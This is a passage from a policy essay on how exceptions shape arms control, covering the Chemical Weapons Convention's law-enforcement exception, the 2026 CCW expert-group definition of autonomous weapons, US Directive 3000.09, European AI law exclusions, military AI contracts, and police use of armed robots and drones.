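Gan assumed the payoffs and the growth rates, so these dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The mechanism is still plausible for other technologies. If a treaty forbids an act but lets the means of doing it grow, a breach takes less time to carry out each year.

Some permitted work has the opposite effect because it makes the forbidden weapon less useful or less dangerous. Gas masks and antidotes reduce what an attacker can gain from nerve agents. In Gan's model, if both countries also do matching, verified safety research, the agreement lasts until month 25.5, about a third longer than it would without that research.

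Turning a capability into a weapon also takes extra work. An army that has a toxic chemical still needs munitions, trained troops and a plan for using them. The need for this work can protect a ban for years, but sometimes it offers hardly any protection, as the small drones dropping tear gas grenades in Ukraine show.

### Some states gain by using the room

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, worked out when cheating on an arms agreement pays. In their model, one state promises not to arm and another watches it. Without inspections, the promise can hold only if

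d × [p + q(1 − p)] × S ≥ d × p × G − k.

Here p is the chance that a state's secret effort succeeds in a given period, and q is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, which the cheat would lose. G is the cheat's gain from success, k is the cost of trying, and d, which is slightly below 1, discounts future payoffs. The left side is the expected punishment and the right side is the temptation.

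The model does not include exceptions, but an exception would affect several of these quantities. A state with lawful stocks and trained staff spends less to cheat and is more likely to succeed. It is also less likely to be detected, because it has an innocent explanation for whatever foreign spies notice.

Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that the reward is 10, the gain from success is 50, the chance of success is 10% and the cost is 1. The promise can then hold if the other state has at least a 33% chance of detecting the effort. If lawful work raises the chance of success to 15% and removes the extra cost, while the reward stays the same, the required chance of detection rises to 71%. The exception has probably also made detection harder.

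Inspections could close that gap, but Coe and Vaynman's main point is that they can also make the inspected state less secure. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If an inspection reveals too much, the inspecting state may do better by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq, though it had nothing to hide, obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections then failed to reassure other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war.

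A police exception creates a similar difficulty. A government that discloses which drug it would use in a hostage rescue helps future hostage-takers bring the right mask or antidote. Even an honest government therefore has a reason to keep the drug secret, and other states cannot tell whether it is doing so for that reason or to hide a violation.

The premise is weakest in assuming that states have a motive to abuse exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats a weapon's military value as the most important influence on whether states want to control it. Many bans cover weapons that few armies want, so few armies are tempted to abuse the exceptions. An exception can even reduce the temptation to break a ban. The ban on lasers that blind permanently still allows lasers that dazzle temporarily, and CNAS thinks this helped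 the ban last, because armies can get a similar effect lawfully.

Still, the premise requires only a few states to use the exception, and they need not be aggressive. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the race for superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as it believes the other is doing the same. A vague exception makes it hard for each to tell whether the other is holding back, so a state may start using the exception because it fears that its rival already has.

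### Disputes take too long to settle

Nineteen years passed between the Moscow siege and the vote on spraying people with drugs like the one used there. The CWC provides no quick way to get a ruling. Under Article XIV, two members may take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both agree. The OPCW's governing bodies may ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it, but they have not asked for one on law enforcement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no member has ever used a challenge inspection.

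Some disputes end quickly without a ruling. Turkey, for example, accepted within months that its long-range tear gas round was unlawful and destroyed the remaining stock. Delay may also be needed to keep members together, and Pakistan abstained in 2021 for this reason.

Drafters can also design a treaty to produce fewer disputes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting a technical body grant exceptions, subject to a veto by the treaty's council. A state would have to ask before acting, whereas under the CWC each government decides for itself what law enforcement requires and others may object afterwards. The paper also favours numerical limits, which avoid arguments over the meaning of words.

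*The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that numerical limits based on computing hardware can miss AI systems that are weapons and burden harmless ones. It proposes regulating AI systems by their intended use and foreseeable effects, as the CWC does with chemicals. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, writes that the more accurately a condition for relaxing a limit on AI captures the danger, the harder it usually is to verify. Slow disputes therefore result partly from choosing an accurate rule.

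### Unchallenged practice changes the rule

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Article 31(3) also requires them to take into account any later agreement between the parties about how to interpret the treaty, and any later practice that "establishes the agreement of the parties". Governments can therefore affect a treaty's meaning through their conduct, without changing its text.

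The UN Charter, for example, says that Security Council decisions on matters of substance need "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this wording would let a permanent member block a resolution by abstaining. But the Council had long interpreted it to mean that such abstentions don't block a resolution, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted that reading.

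That kind of change needs very wide acceptance. According to the *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) of the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, practice has this force only if it shows an understanding of the treaty that the parties share and accept. Conduct by only some parties is a supplementary aid under Article 32 and carries less weight. Silence may count as acceptance, but only when the circumstances call for a reaction. The Commission also presumes that parties mean to interpret a treaty, not amend it. The UN General Assembly took note of these conclusions in *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018) and encouraged governments to circulate them widely.

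The Moscow siege falls far short of the test, because it was one operation by one state and 85 states have since voted against treating such use as law enforcement. The majority's reading also fails the test, because ten states voted against it. In strict law, then, the meaning is still disputed and has not changed.

The premise is stronger as a claim about politics. Governments usually act on their own lawyers' advice long before any court is involved, and a precedent that nobody contested makes permissive advice easier to give. American officials cited police use of tear gas around the world as such a precedent when they defended its use in Vietnam. But objecting is easy, and a few public statements can stop a practice from looking accepted. Later practice can also tighten a rule, as it did when NPT members gave up on peaceful nuclear explosions.

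### What exceptions buy

The main argument for exceptions is that they get more states to join a treaty, which binds only its members. Finke notes that the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which lets no state keep such weapons, has 95 signatories, none of them nuclear-armed. The five nuclear powers that the NPT exempts have all joined it. The comparison is imperfect because those five would probably reject any treaty that took away their nuclear deterrent, even one with smaller exceptions.

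The CWC is a better example. Of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared by 2023, Russia and the United States declared about 68,000. A treaty without those two would have left out more than nine-tenths of these weapons. The U.S. Senate approved the convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26. It needed 67 votes, so it would have failed if eight supporters had switched. Nobody knows how many would have done so if the treaty had banned police from using tear gas, but senators cared enough about tear gas to attach a condition about its military use.

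Exceptions also allow uses that a ban should not prevent. Hospitals, for example, need fentanyl. A state that is allowed to develop masks and antidotes can give up its own chemical weapons even if it suspects that a neighbour has kept some. Without those defences, it would have more reason to keep a stock for retaliation.

A rule that permits too little can also collapse. CNAS gives the example of early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare and aerial bombardment. States held back at first, but the rules did not fit how submarines and aircraft fought, and the restraint did not last.

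Finally, states can narrow an exception later. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a Canadian study, found that all six treaties it examined had followed less restrictive agreements. For example, a 1980 protocol restricted landmines without banning antipersonnel mines, and the ban followed in 1997. On this view, signing a flawed treaty now and improving it is better than waiting for a perfect one.

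Under this plan, states that value an exception can resist its removal, as Russia did. Finke suggests the reverse order for AI, in which states would first cap the computing power used to train a system, then relax the cap once they agree on conditions for doing so safely. The proposed agreement would last five years, with a possible two-year extension. During that time, a deadlock would leave the cap in place and hurt states that wanted looser limits, whereas a deadlock over the CWC's wording helped such states.

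These benefits justify having exceptions, but not any particular wording. The 2002 *Bulletin* editorial suggested that the CWC's drafters left out a duty to declare all police chemicals only because they ran out of time. If so, a somewhat tighter exception might have lost the treaty few members or none.

### The missing comparison

We can't measure what the law enforcement exception did because there is no CWC without it for comparison. Critics tend to compare the real treaty with a stricter one that has the same members, while defenders tend to compare it with a stricter one that Russia or the United States never joined.

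The CWC's greatest success is that by July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles under international verification. Scher and colleagues add that members declared 97 production facilities, most of which have been verifiably destroyed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the CWC and the NPT among the strongest precedents for a binding agreement on AI.

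This record shows that a disputed exception need not ruin a whole ban. It is weaker evidence about the disputed part, because members mainly destroyed Schedule 1 agents such as sarin and mustard gas, which the exception never covered. A ban can work well against the weapons it clearly covers while weakening around those an exception might allow.

The evidence on incapacitating chemicals fits either explanation. Critics can say that the exception kept Russian research going and gave Iranian scientists a precedent. Defenders can answer that both governments would have done the work anyway and hidden it. Comparing countries does not settle the question either, because a government that limits its police to riot control agents, as Germany does, probably had little interest in stronger chemicals to begin with.

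### When the argument should apply to another technology

Researchers can check four conditions while a ban is still being drafted.

| Condition | How to test it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot tell permitted work from forbidden work | Give inspectors a mixture of real or simulated sites, with only the access that the treaty would allow | They find nearly all the forbidden work and raise few false alarms |
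| The step from permitted to forbidden work is short | Estimate how long a lawful programme would need to make the switch, and how long other states would need to notice and respond | Other states could respond in time |
| A capable state wants what the ban forbids | Examine budgets, purchases, military exercises and resistance to narrower wording | No such state exists, or the permitted version meets its needs |
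| Disputes last longer than development | Compare the time from a formal complaint to a decision with the time a new system takes to enter service | Decisions usually come first |

If the argument is right, then where all four premises hold, more states will adopt the practice in the ten years after a state first uses the exception in a contested way, and fewer will object each time it happens. Ten years is arbitrary, so researchers should choose the period, and define adoption and objection, before they look at the results.

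If the practice does not spread, or if objections grow, the argument fails for that technology. If bans weaken just as often where the four conditions are absent, something other than the exception is probably weakening them. The fairest comparisons would be between exceptions in the same treaty, because they share members and a political climate. In the CWC, the police exception has caused far more trouble than the one-tonne allowance for protective research and similar purposes. This fits the argument, but it is not an independent test, because the conditions came from the chemical cases.

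## Autonomous weapons: exceptions for defence and national security

States have not yet agreed on a treaty restricting autonomous weapons, so they can still argue over what exceptions it should contain. Many governments want to keep weapons that can shoot down a missile faster than a person could react. Lawmakers have also excluded military AI from general AI laws, usually by exempting whatever a government does for defence or national security.

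### Why navies and air defenders want an exception

A warship's last defence against a missile is often a gun that finds and shoots targets by itself. The American Phalanx, in service since 1980, combines a radar with a rotating 20-millimetre cannon. A sailor switches on the automatic mode and can stop it, but does not choose each target.

Suppose a missile flies 5 metres above the sea towards a ship whose radar is 20 metres up. The curve of the Earth hides the missile from the radar until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile then arrives in about 93 seconds, and at 800 metres per second in about 35. If the ship's gun is effective only over the last two kilometres, it has about seven seconds to hit the slower missile and two and a half to hit the faster one. A sailor who had to approve each shot would use up most of that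 time, and could not approve them all if four missiles arrived together.

These guns also work in fairly simple conditions. They usually fire at objects with nobody on board, close to the ship and for a few seconds at a time, while the crew watches. Norway's delegate made this point at UN talks in August 2026, according to the automatic transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Norway had no problem with a definition of autonomous weapons that covered ship guns, because it thought they raised no particular concern about human control.

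If Norway is right, navies hardly need an exception, because a rule that requires supervision, a limited area and an off switch would still allow their guns. At the same meeting, China said instead that the talks should not cover long-standing weapons that international law already regulates. A navy might also worry that lawyers will later interpret "human control" more strictly, and so prefer an explicit exception to a promise that the rules will not affect it.

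A defensive weapon can still kill the wrong people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, built to shoot down missiles and aircraft, were operating largely automatically when they destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

### Three hard cases for the word "defensive"

Drafters who want to exempt defensive weapons from a ban would have to define them without help from the law of war. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so a soldier defending a trench has to obey the same rules as one attacking it.

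**A border turret** stays on its owner's side of the border and fires only at people who approach. South Korea tested an armed sentry robot near its border with North Korea in 2010, and Israel has installed remotely operated guns along the Gaza fence. If such a turret chose its own targets, its position and purpose would be as defensive as those of a ship's gun, but its targets would be people, who might be refugees, farmers or soldiers trying to surrender. The argument that humans react too slowly also fails, because a person needs more than 20 minutes to walk two kilometres, which gives an operator time to decide whether to fire.

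Ukraine uses small interceptor drones to ram or blow up Russian attack drones before they reach cities. This use is clearly defensive, and the targets are machines. But an interceptor is a fast aircraft with a camera and often an explosive charge, and it becomes an attack weapon if its owner loads software that recognises trucks or people. An inspector who had examined the airframe the day before would have found nothing wrong.

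A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Israel's Harpy, developed to destroy air-defence radars, is an early example. An army could fly similar weapons around one of its bases and describe them as guards. The accuracy of that description depends largely on the patrol area. Increasing the patrol radius from 10 to 30 kilometres may only require a new setting, but it expands the area from about 310 to about 2,800 square kilometres, which could include villages and enemy positions across a front line.

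A ship's gun and a border turret are both defensive, so purpose alone does not distinguish the first, which most states accept, from the second, which worries them most. More useful criteria are what the weapon can recognise as a target, where it may fire, how long it may search and whether somebody can stop it. But most of these limits are set in software, which outsiders cannot easily inspect.

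### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

The states in the CCW spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement by consensus, in a Group of Governmental Experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, covered any combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It made no exception for defensive systems, but it allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later. By August 2026, delegates were discussing a version of this clause that also allowed for later inclusions. Italy wanted to leave any exclusion of specific weapons to the negotiation of a treaty.

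Several states tried to narrow the definition straight away. At the session that opened on 31 August, Israel proposed replacing "can" with "is designed to", arguing that design better reflects a weapon's intended use and that other weapons rules already refer to design. India also preferred "designed to", though it did not insist. China wanted the text to describe these systems as designed to kill people.

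Switzerland objected that this would shift attention from what a system can do to what its maker says it is for. Norway called design intent "a very fickle thing to prove", since most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect that armies can use for various purposes. India itself mentioned a cautionary example, the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, which covers only munitions "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people. States have long disagreed about that phrase. For example, armies can say that white phosphorus shells are primarily for making smoke, although white phosphorus burns people severely.

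The group adopted its final report at the end of that week. Paragraph 25, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers any weapon or set of weapons combined with technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", must do so "in a way that results in loss of life", and must need no "intervention by a human being operating the system".

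Before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood these words. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose of its design or on its primary function. The group had considered proposals to use each of these two criteria and had not adopted them.

This was the week's most important decision for defensive systems. Ships' guns are meant mainly to destroy missiles, but many can also hit a crewed aircraft or a small boat, so paragraph 25 probably covers them. That does not make them unlawful because, as Pakistan pointed out during the debate, the paragraph only sets the scope of the discussion and prohibits nothing. It is less clear whether the paragraph covers interceptor drones. If a drone's software can recognise only other drones, its owner could argue that it cannot engage a target in a way that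 kills anyone.

The words "loss of life" came from a separate dispute. The United States and Russia both insisted that the definition mention lethality, and the chair had proposed "with lethal force". Belgium warned on 1 September, according to the United Nations transcript, that this could leave out cyber weapons and "less than lethal" weapons. The final wording carries a similar risk. The chair's explanation that a system only has to be capable of killing reduces that risk, and a subparagraph adds that such a system is still covered when it is used only to injure people or damage objects. But the maker of a drone that fires stun darts could still say that the drone is not lethal. The chemical cases give reason to be wary of that argument, since Russian officials also described the gas in the Moscow theatre as non-lethal.

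Aurel Sari, who wrote the EJIL: Talk! analysis, thinks the definition may be too broad in another respect. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which meant parts that a weapon needs to work. The phrase "operating together" is looser. In a network where any of several sensors may find the target and any of several launchers may fire, the combination that counts as the weapon can change from one engagement to the next. A radar could then need a legal review as part of a weapon merely because it might contribute to an autonomous attack. Missile defences are often networks of this kind, so states that own them may later use the problem to argue for an exclusion.

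### Targets that people have already chosen

Paragraph 25 has one real exception. Its first subparagraph excludes a system if the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack have determined "the specific target or specific group of targets". A missile that a pilot fires at a particular tank is not an autonomous weapon under this definition, even though it steers itself.

Most delegations accepted the principle but disagreed about the word "group". Pakistan noted that, in practice, armies define groups of targets by their characteristics. If such a group counted as specific, a weapon sent to search a wide area for any tank would fall outside the definition, and the exception would leave very little for the rule to cover. The ICRC made the same objection and proposed "group of specific targets".

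The chair kept his own wording but recorded an understanding that answers much of the objection. A specific group is one that the personnel have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If they have chosen only a category and the system decides which members of it to attack, the system still falls within the definition. Norway had said a few days earlier that a convoy of tanks moving down a certain road is a specific group, but enemy vehicles in general are not.

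Brazil was more concerned about time. A fire-and-forget missile reaches its target soon after launch, so the person who fires it has a good idea of the circumstances in which it will strike. A loitering munition might search for the same target for hours or days. In that time the target may have moved next to a school, or its crew may have surrendered. Brazil therefore wanted the exception to apply only if people had also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement.

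Other states found this hard to put into practice. China pointed out that some weapons dating back to the First World War are set off by their victims, so no operator can know when they will act. It feared that Brazil's condition would classify many such weapons as "autonomous". Singapore said that a commander can anticipate circumstances but never determine them, and Israel thought that only the choice of target should matter. All three objections have some force, but a loitering munition that guards a base for two days shows why Brazil raised the issue, since the longer a weapon searches, the less anyone can predict from the original human choice what it will hit.

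### What the group deleted

The December draft also had an exception for keeping forbidden weapons. It called on states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that they could not use in compliance with international humanitarian law. But it let them keep, acquire or transfer such weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, "only in the minimum quantity necessary", and required them to destroy any they no longer needed.

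*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants at a January 2026 consultation called this a loophole. The chair replied that he had taken the idea from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. His critics answered that the convention bans a defined set of weapons and requires states to report on those they keep, while the draft included the permission but not the reporting requirement.

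The clause had two further weaknesses. It would have applied only to weapons that a government admitted it could not use lawfully, and few governments are likely to admit that. A limit on quantity also restricts autonomous weapons less than it restricts landmines, because the dangerous part may be software. An army that keeps ten drones for training can copy their targeting program onto ten thousand others.

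The retention clause was apparently deleted on 3 September 2026, when the chair removed a paragraph with the same number and subject, according to the United Nations transcript. He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. They had reason to, because it removed both a doubtful exception and the rule it qualified, a call not to make or transfer unlawful systems.

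Other parts disappeared during the last two days. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also refers only to international humanitarian law, where earlier drafts mentioned international law in general. That change matters for policing because human rights law governs it.

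Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". The American delegate had called his remaining concerns technical and said the text had to state the law accurately for countries that belong to different treaties. Turkey had also objected to the broader reference to international law. Austria's delegate told a later meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Under a consensus rule, even a well-founded legal objection can remove a limit that nearly everyone else supports.

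Turkey accepted the result with a reservation that comes close to a defensive exception. It recorded its view that the text does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". The other states did not adopt this reading, but Turkey could cite it if anyone later challenged one of its weapons.

### The ICRC's limits on targets

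The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two limits on autonomous weapons that would still allow most missile defences, without using the word "defensive". The first would ban weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

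The phrase "by nature" excludes objects that are only temporarily military. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. A machine is less likely to be wrong about a warship, because the ship will still be a warship an hour later.

Under these limits, a ship's gun and a city's interceptor drones would remain legal, but a border turret that shot at people without an operator's decision would not. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violating the laws of war, because the weapons would have to recognise soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also warned that such weapons could spread to law enforcement.

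Under the proposal, an army that expects a mass infantry assault would have to give up automatic guns, even though it might want them as much as a navy does. The limit would also be hard to verify, because a target profile is software. Even so, the type of target is a better dividing line than defence, because an army cannot plausibly describe a person as a missile, whereas it can describe nearly any operation as defensive.

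The group did not adopt a ban on systems that target people. The ICRC still urged states to treat the draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations, and said a future treaty would need both limits.

### The choice before the Review Conference

The final report is not a treaty, and it did not start negotiations on one. At a preparatory meeting in September, the chair explained that the group had recommended that the Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026, endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work would continue (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, meeting transcript).

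By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, about 55% of its 128 members. Austria said another mandate merely to talk would not settle anything. Russia wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions" and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Turkey had already said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

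A single member of the CCW can block negotiations even if a 55% majority wants them. CWC members were able to vote in 2021 to settle what "law enforcement" excludes, but opponents of a ban in the CCW cannot be outvoted, because it works by consensus. Supporters of a ban therefore have to choose between accepting the exceptions that military powers want and negotiating somewhere else, probably without those powers.

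### The exemptions in US Directive 3000.09

US Department of Defense policy has included a written exception for defensive autonomous weapons since 2012. Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force, as shown in the annotated edition by Scharre (2023), who helped write the original policy.

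New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before the military fields them. The 2023 directive exempts four groups from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship against very fast or massed attacks, if they select only objects as targets;
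- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming a drone's electronics.

The exemption for bases and ships is a good model of careful drafting. It depends on the target, the place, the kind of attack and the presence of a supervisor, so calling a weapon defensive is not enough to exempt it. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is looser because it does not require a fast or massed attack. A drone boat on a raid near an enemy port could carry a gun that is exempt because it defends the boat. As armies buy more uncrewed vehicles, this exemption will cover more weapons.

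The non-lethal exemption is also narrower than it sounds. A machine that chose people to stun or gas would still need senior review, although paragraph 25 of the UN text might not cover such a machine. Exempt weapons still have to pass legal review and testing, but senior officials don't have to consider each new type.

The table compares how the UN definition, the ICRC's proposal and the 2023 directive would treat the ship's gun and the three hard cases, assuming each weapon selects its own targets.

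| Weapon | UN paragraph 25 | ICRC's proposed limits | Exempt from US senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against missiles | Probably covered | Allowed | Yes, if supervised |
| Border turret that fires at people | Covered | Banned | No |
| Interceptor drone | Unclear if it recognises only drones | Allowed against military drones | Yes, if supervised and used for the local defence of a base |
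| Loitering munition guarding a base | Covered | Allowed only against targets such as tanks | Probably not, if it patrols a wide area |

In June 2026 the US government ordered a revision of the directive. Because the directive is internal policy, the Pentagon can widen or narrow its exemptions without a vote in Congress or the consent of any other country. This makes the directive easier to correct or weaken than a treaty.

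### National-security exclusions in European AI law

Europe's two main legal instruments on AI exclude military systems. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems that anyone places on the market, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies.

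The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the AI Act's exclusion. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a hospital, the system has to meet the Act's requirements, though the army's own use stays outside them. If a police force takes over a system built for the military, the Act applies to the police use. The boundary is less clear when an interior ministry or intelligence agency says it is watching a protest movement for national security reasons. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020, in a case about the retention of phone and internet data, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but that case did not concern a law with an explicit exclusion like the AI Act's.

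EU lawmakers excluded defence and national security from the AI Act because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, and because the Act is mainly a product safety law. They also considered international law a more suitable way to regulate lethal force. This last argument is less convincing because states have not agreed on international rules for autonomous weapons, and Russia and others say that existing international law is enough.

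The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 members, opened its own convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence at all, as defence is outside the Council of Europe's remit. A state is "not required" to apply the convention to activities that protect national security interests, on the understanding that it still respects international law, including human rights, and its own democratic institutions.

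That condition improves on a bare exclusion, but it adds little to states' existing obligations. The convention also requires only that an activity be "related to" protecting national security, which is looser than the EU's "exclusively". Unlike the CWC, which requires states to declare their tear gas, neither instrument requires a government to tell an outside body when it relies on the exclusion, so researchers cannot count how often governments do so.

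Neither instrument bans autonomous weapons, so these exclusions do not weaken a ban in the way that the police exception may have weakened the CWC. Instead, they leave a gap in regulation. EU law requires a company that sells AI for hiring staff to document the system's risks, but a company selling AI that chooses targets is accountable mainly to its customer.

### Military contracts and the phrase "any lawful use"

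Companies can also limit military AI through their contracts, and a dispute over such terms became public in early 2026. Anthropic, which supplied AI models to the Pentagon, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept all lawful uses. In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged Hegseth's decision in court.

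Anthropic argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to control autonomous weapons, but it did not object to such weapons in principle. It accepted that they might one day be important for national defence, and said it had been willing to allow its models to be used for missile defence. The company therefore made an exception for defensive systems, as the governments in Geneva had, and for much the same reason. Pentagon officials answered that decisions about lawful military operations belong to the government, not a private supplier. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not a company's management.

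OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Under the terms OpenAI published, the military may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

The clause restricts autonomous weapons only where another rule already requires human control. American law has no general ban on such weapons, and Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without requiring a person to control each engagement. The clause therefore forbids only what the military is already barred from doing. It may still be useful, because it gives the company contractual grounds to object to a breach.

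A limit defined by policy can also change when the policy does, and four months later the government ordered a revision of the directive. OpenAI had anticipated this problem and said that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so later changes would not loosen its terms. It also said that its security-cleared staff would stay involved and that its models would run only in the cloud, which makes them hard to build into a weapon that has to work without a connection.

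The technical restriction is probably worth more than the wording, because a company can check where its model runs, but on a classified network it may have trouble finding out what a particular answer was used for. Cloud-only access still allows some military uses that matter. A model in a data centre could rank targets for a weapon in the field, and a person who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds may satisfy a rule on human control without exercising much judgment.

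## Police use: armed robots and the EU ban on live facial recognition

A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated in the CCW might not apply to the police. A 2001 amendment extended the CCW to civil wars but expressly excluded riots and isolated acts of violence. States could give a new protocol a wider scope, but the report the expert group adopted in September 2026 refers only to international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. A treaty on that basis would apply to an army that used machines to choose and shoot people, but probably not to a police force that used the same machines against rioters.

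The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to the police, and its condition that the types and quantities of chemicals be consistent with a permitted purpose helped make Turkey give up its tear gas mortar rounds. A treaty limited to armed conflict would place no such condition on police robots, so critics would have to rely on human rights and national law.

### What human rights law requires

Under human rights law, police may use force only if it is necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to it, and they may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School sets out these tests in Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* (2025), a newsletter from a disarmament group. She argues that an autonomous weapon would have difficulty meeting them, because it could not interpret a complex situation or persuade a suspect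 to surrender. At a protest, it would have to distinguish demonstrators who threaten someone's life from those who do not, and fear of the weapon might keep people from attending.

AI systems can now converse fluently, so Docherty's point about talking is dated, but fluency does not show that a machine can judge whether a frightened man is about to drop his knife. The argument also applies mainly to autonomous machines. When an officer controls the weapon remotely, a person still decides, though with a poorer view of the scene.

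The ICRC warned in August 2026 that if armies develop autonomous weapons that target people, police and other security forces may start to use them, and that this would probably be incompatible with human rights law. Its proposed ban would cover developing such weapons "in all circumstances" as well as using them. A ban on development would help limit police use even if the treaty had no provision on police, because there would be fewer military models to adapt.

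Reaching Critical Will accuses a few heavily armed states of trying to keep human rights law out of the UN talks. It also objects to their insistence on the word "lethal". If they succeed, a treaty could fail to cover a police drone that stuns rioters, both because there is no armed conflict and because the drone's maker does not call it lethal.

### Dallas, San Francisco and Hebron

American police first killed someone with a robot in July 2016. A gunman in Dallas had shot five officers dead and was holding out in a college building. After negotiations failed, police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated them. The robot had almost no autonomy and was not built as a weapon.

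In 2022 San Francisco debated whether its police could use robots to kill. A new California law required police to get local approval for their military-style equipment, so the department had to submit a policy on its robots, which it used for bomb disposal and reconnaissance. A city supervisor added a sentence forbidding police to use robots as force against anyone. The police replaced it with one that allowed them to kill with a robot when lives were in imminent danger and no other option would work as well. On 29 November the Board of Supervisors approved a version of this policy by 8 votes to 3. After a week of protests, the board barred lethal use and sent the question back to a committee.

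The police exception in San Francisco failed largely because the department had to ask for it in public before using it, which Russia never had to do with the gas it used in Moscow. But the reversal was one city's political choice, and a later board could change it.

In the same year the Israeli army installed remotely operated turrets in the West Bank, at a checkpoint in Hebron and at the Aroub refugee camp. They can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at crowds. Software helps track a target, and a soldier decides when to shoot. The turrets do police work in occupied territory under military control, so their use is hard to classify as either war or law enforcement. They would also need little physical change to become autonomous, because the sensors, aiming software and gun are already connected.

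### North Dakota's ban on armed drones

In 2015 Rick Becker, a Republican state representative in North Dakota, introduced a bill to make police get a warrant before using drones for surveillance. Under the bill, state agencies also could not authorise a drone armed with "any lethal or non-lethal weapons", as quoted by The New American, a conservative magazine. Its examples included pepper spray, beanbag guns and sound weapons.

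The state's Peace Officers Association asked for a change, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *North Dakota becomes first state to legalize weaponized police drones*, and the final law banned only lethal weapons. This made North Dakota the first American state to allow armed police drones, which could carry weapons such as tear gas, rubber bullets and Tasers, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *North Dakota Legalizes Armed Police Drones* (2015). Becker still thought there should be a clear red line: "Drones should not be weaponized. Period." But the police lobby had promised not to oppose the bill if legislators accepted its amendment, and he agreed in order to save the warrant requirement, according to WNIJ (2015).

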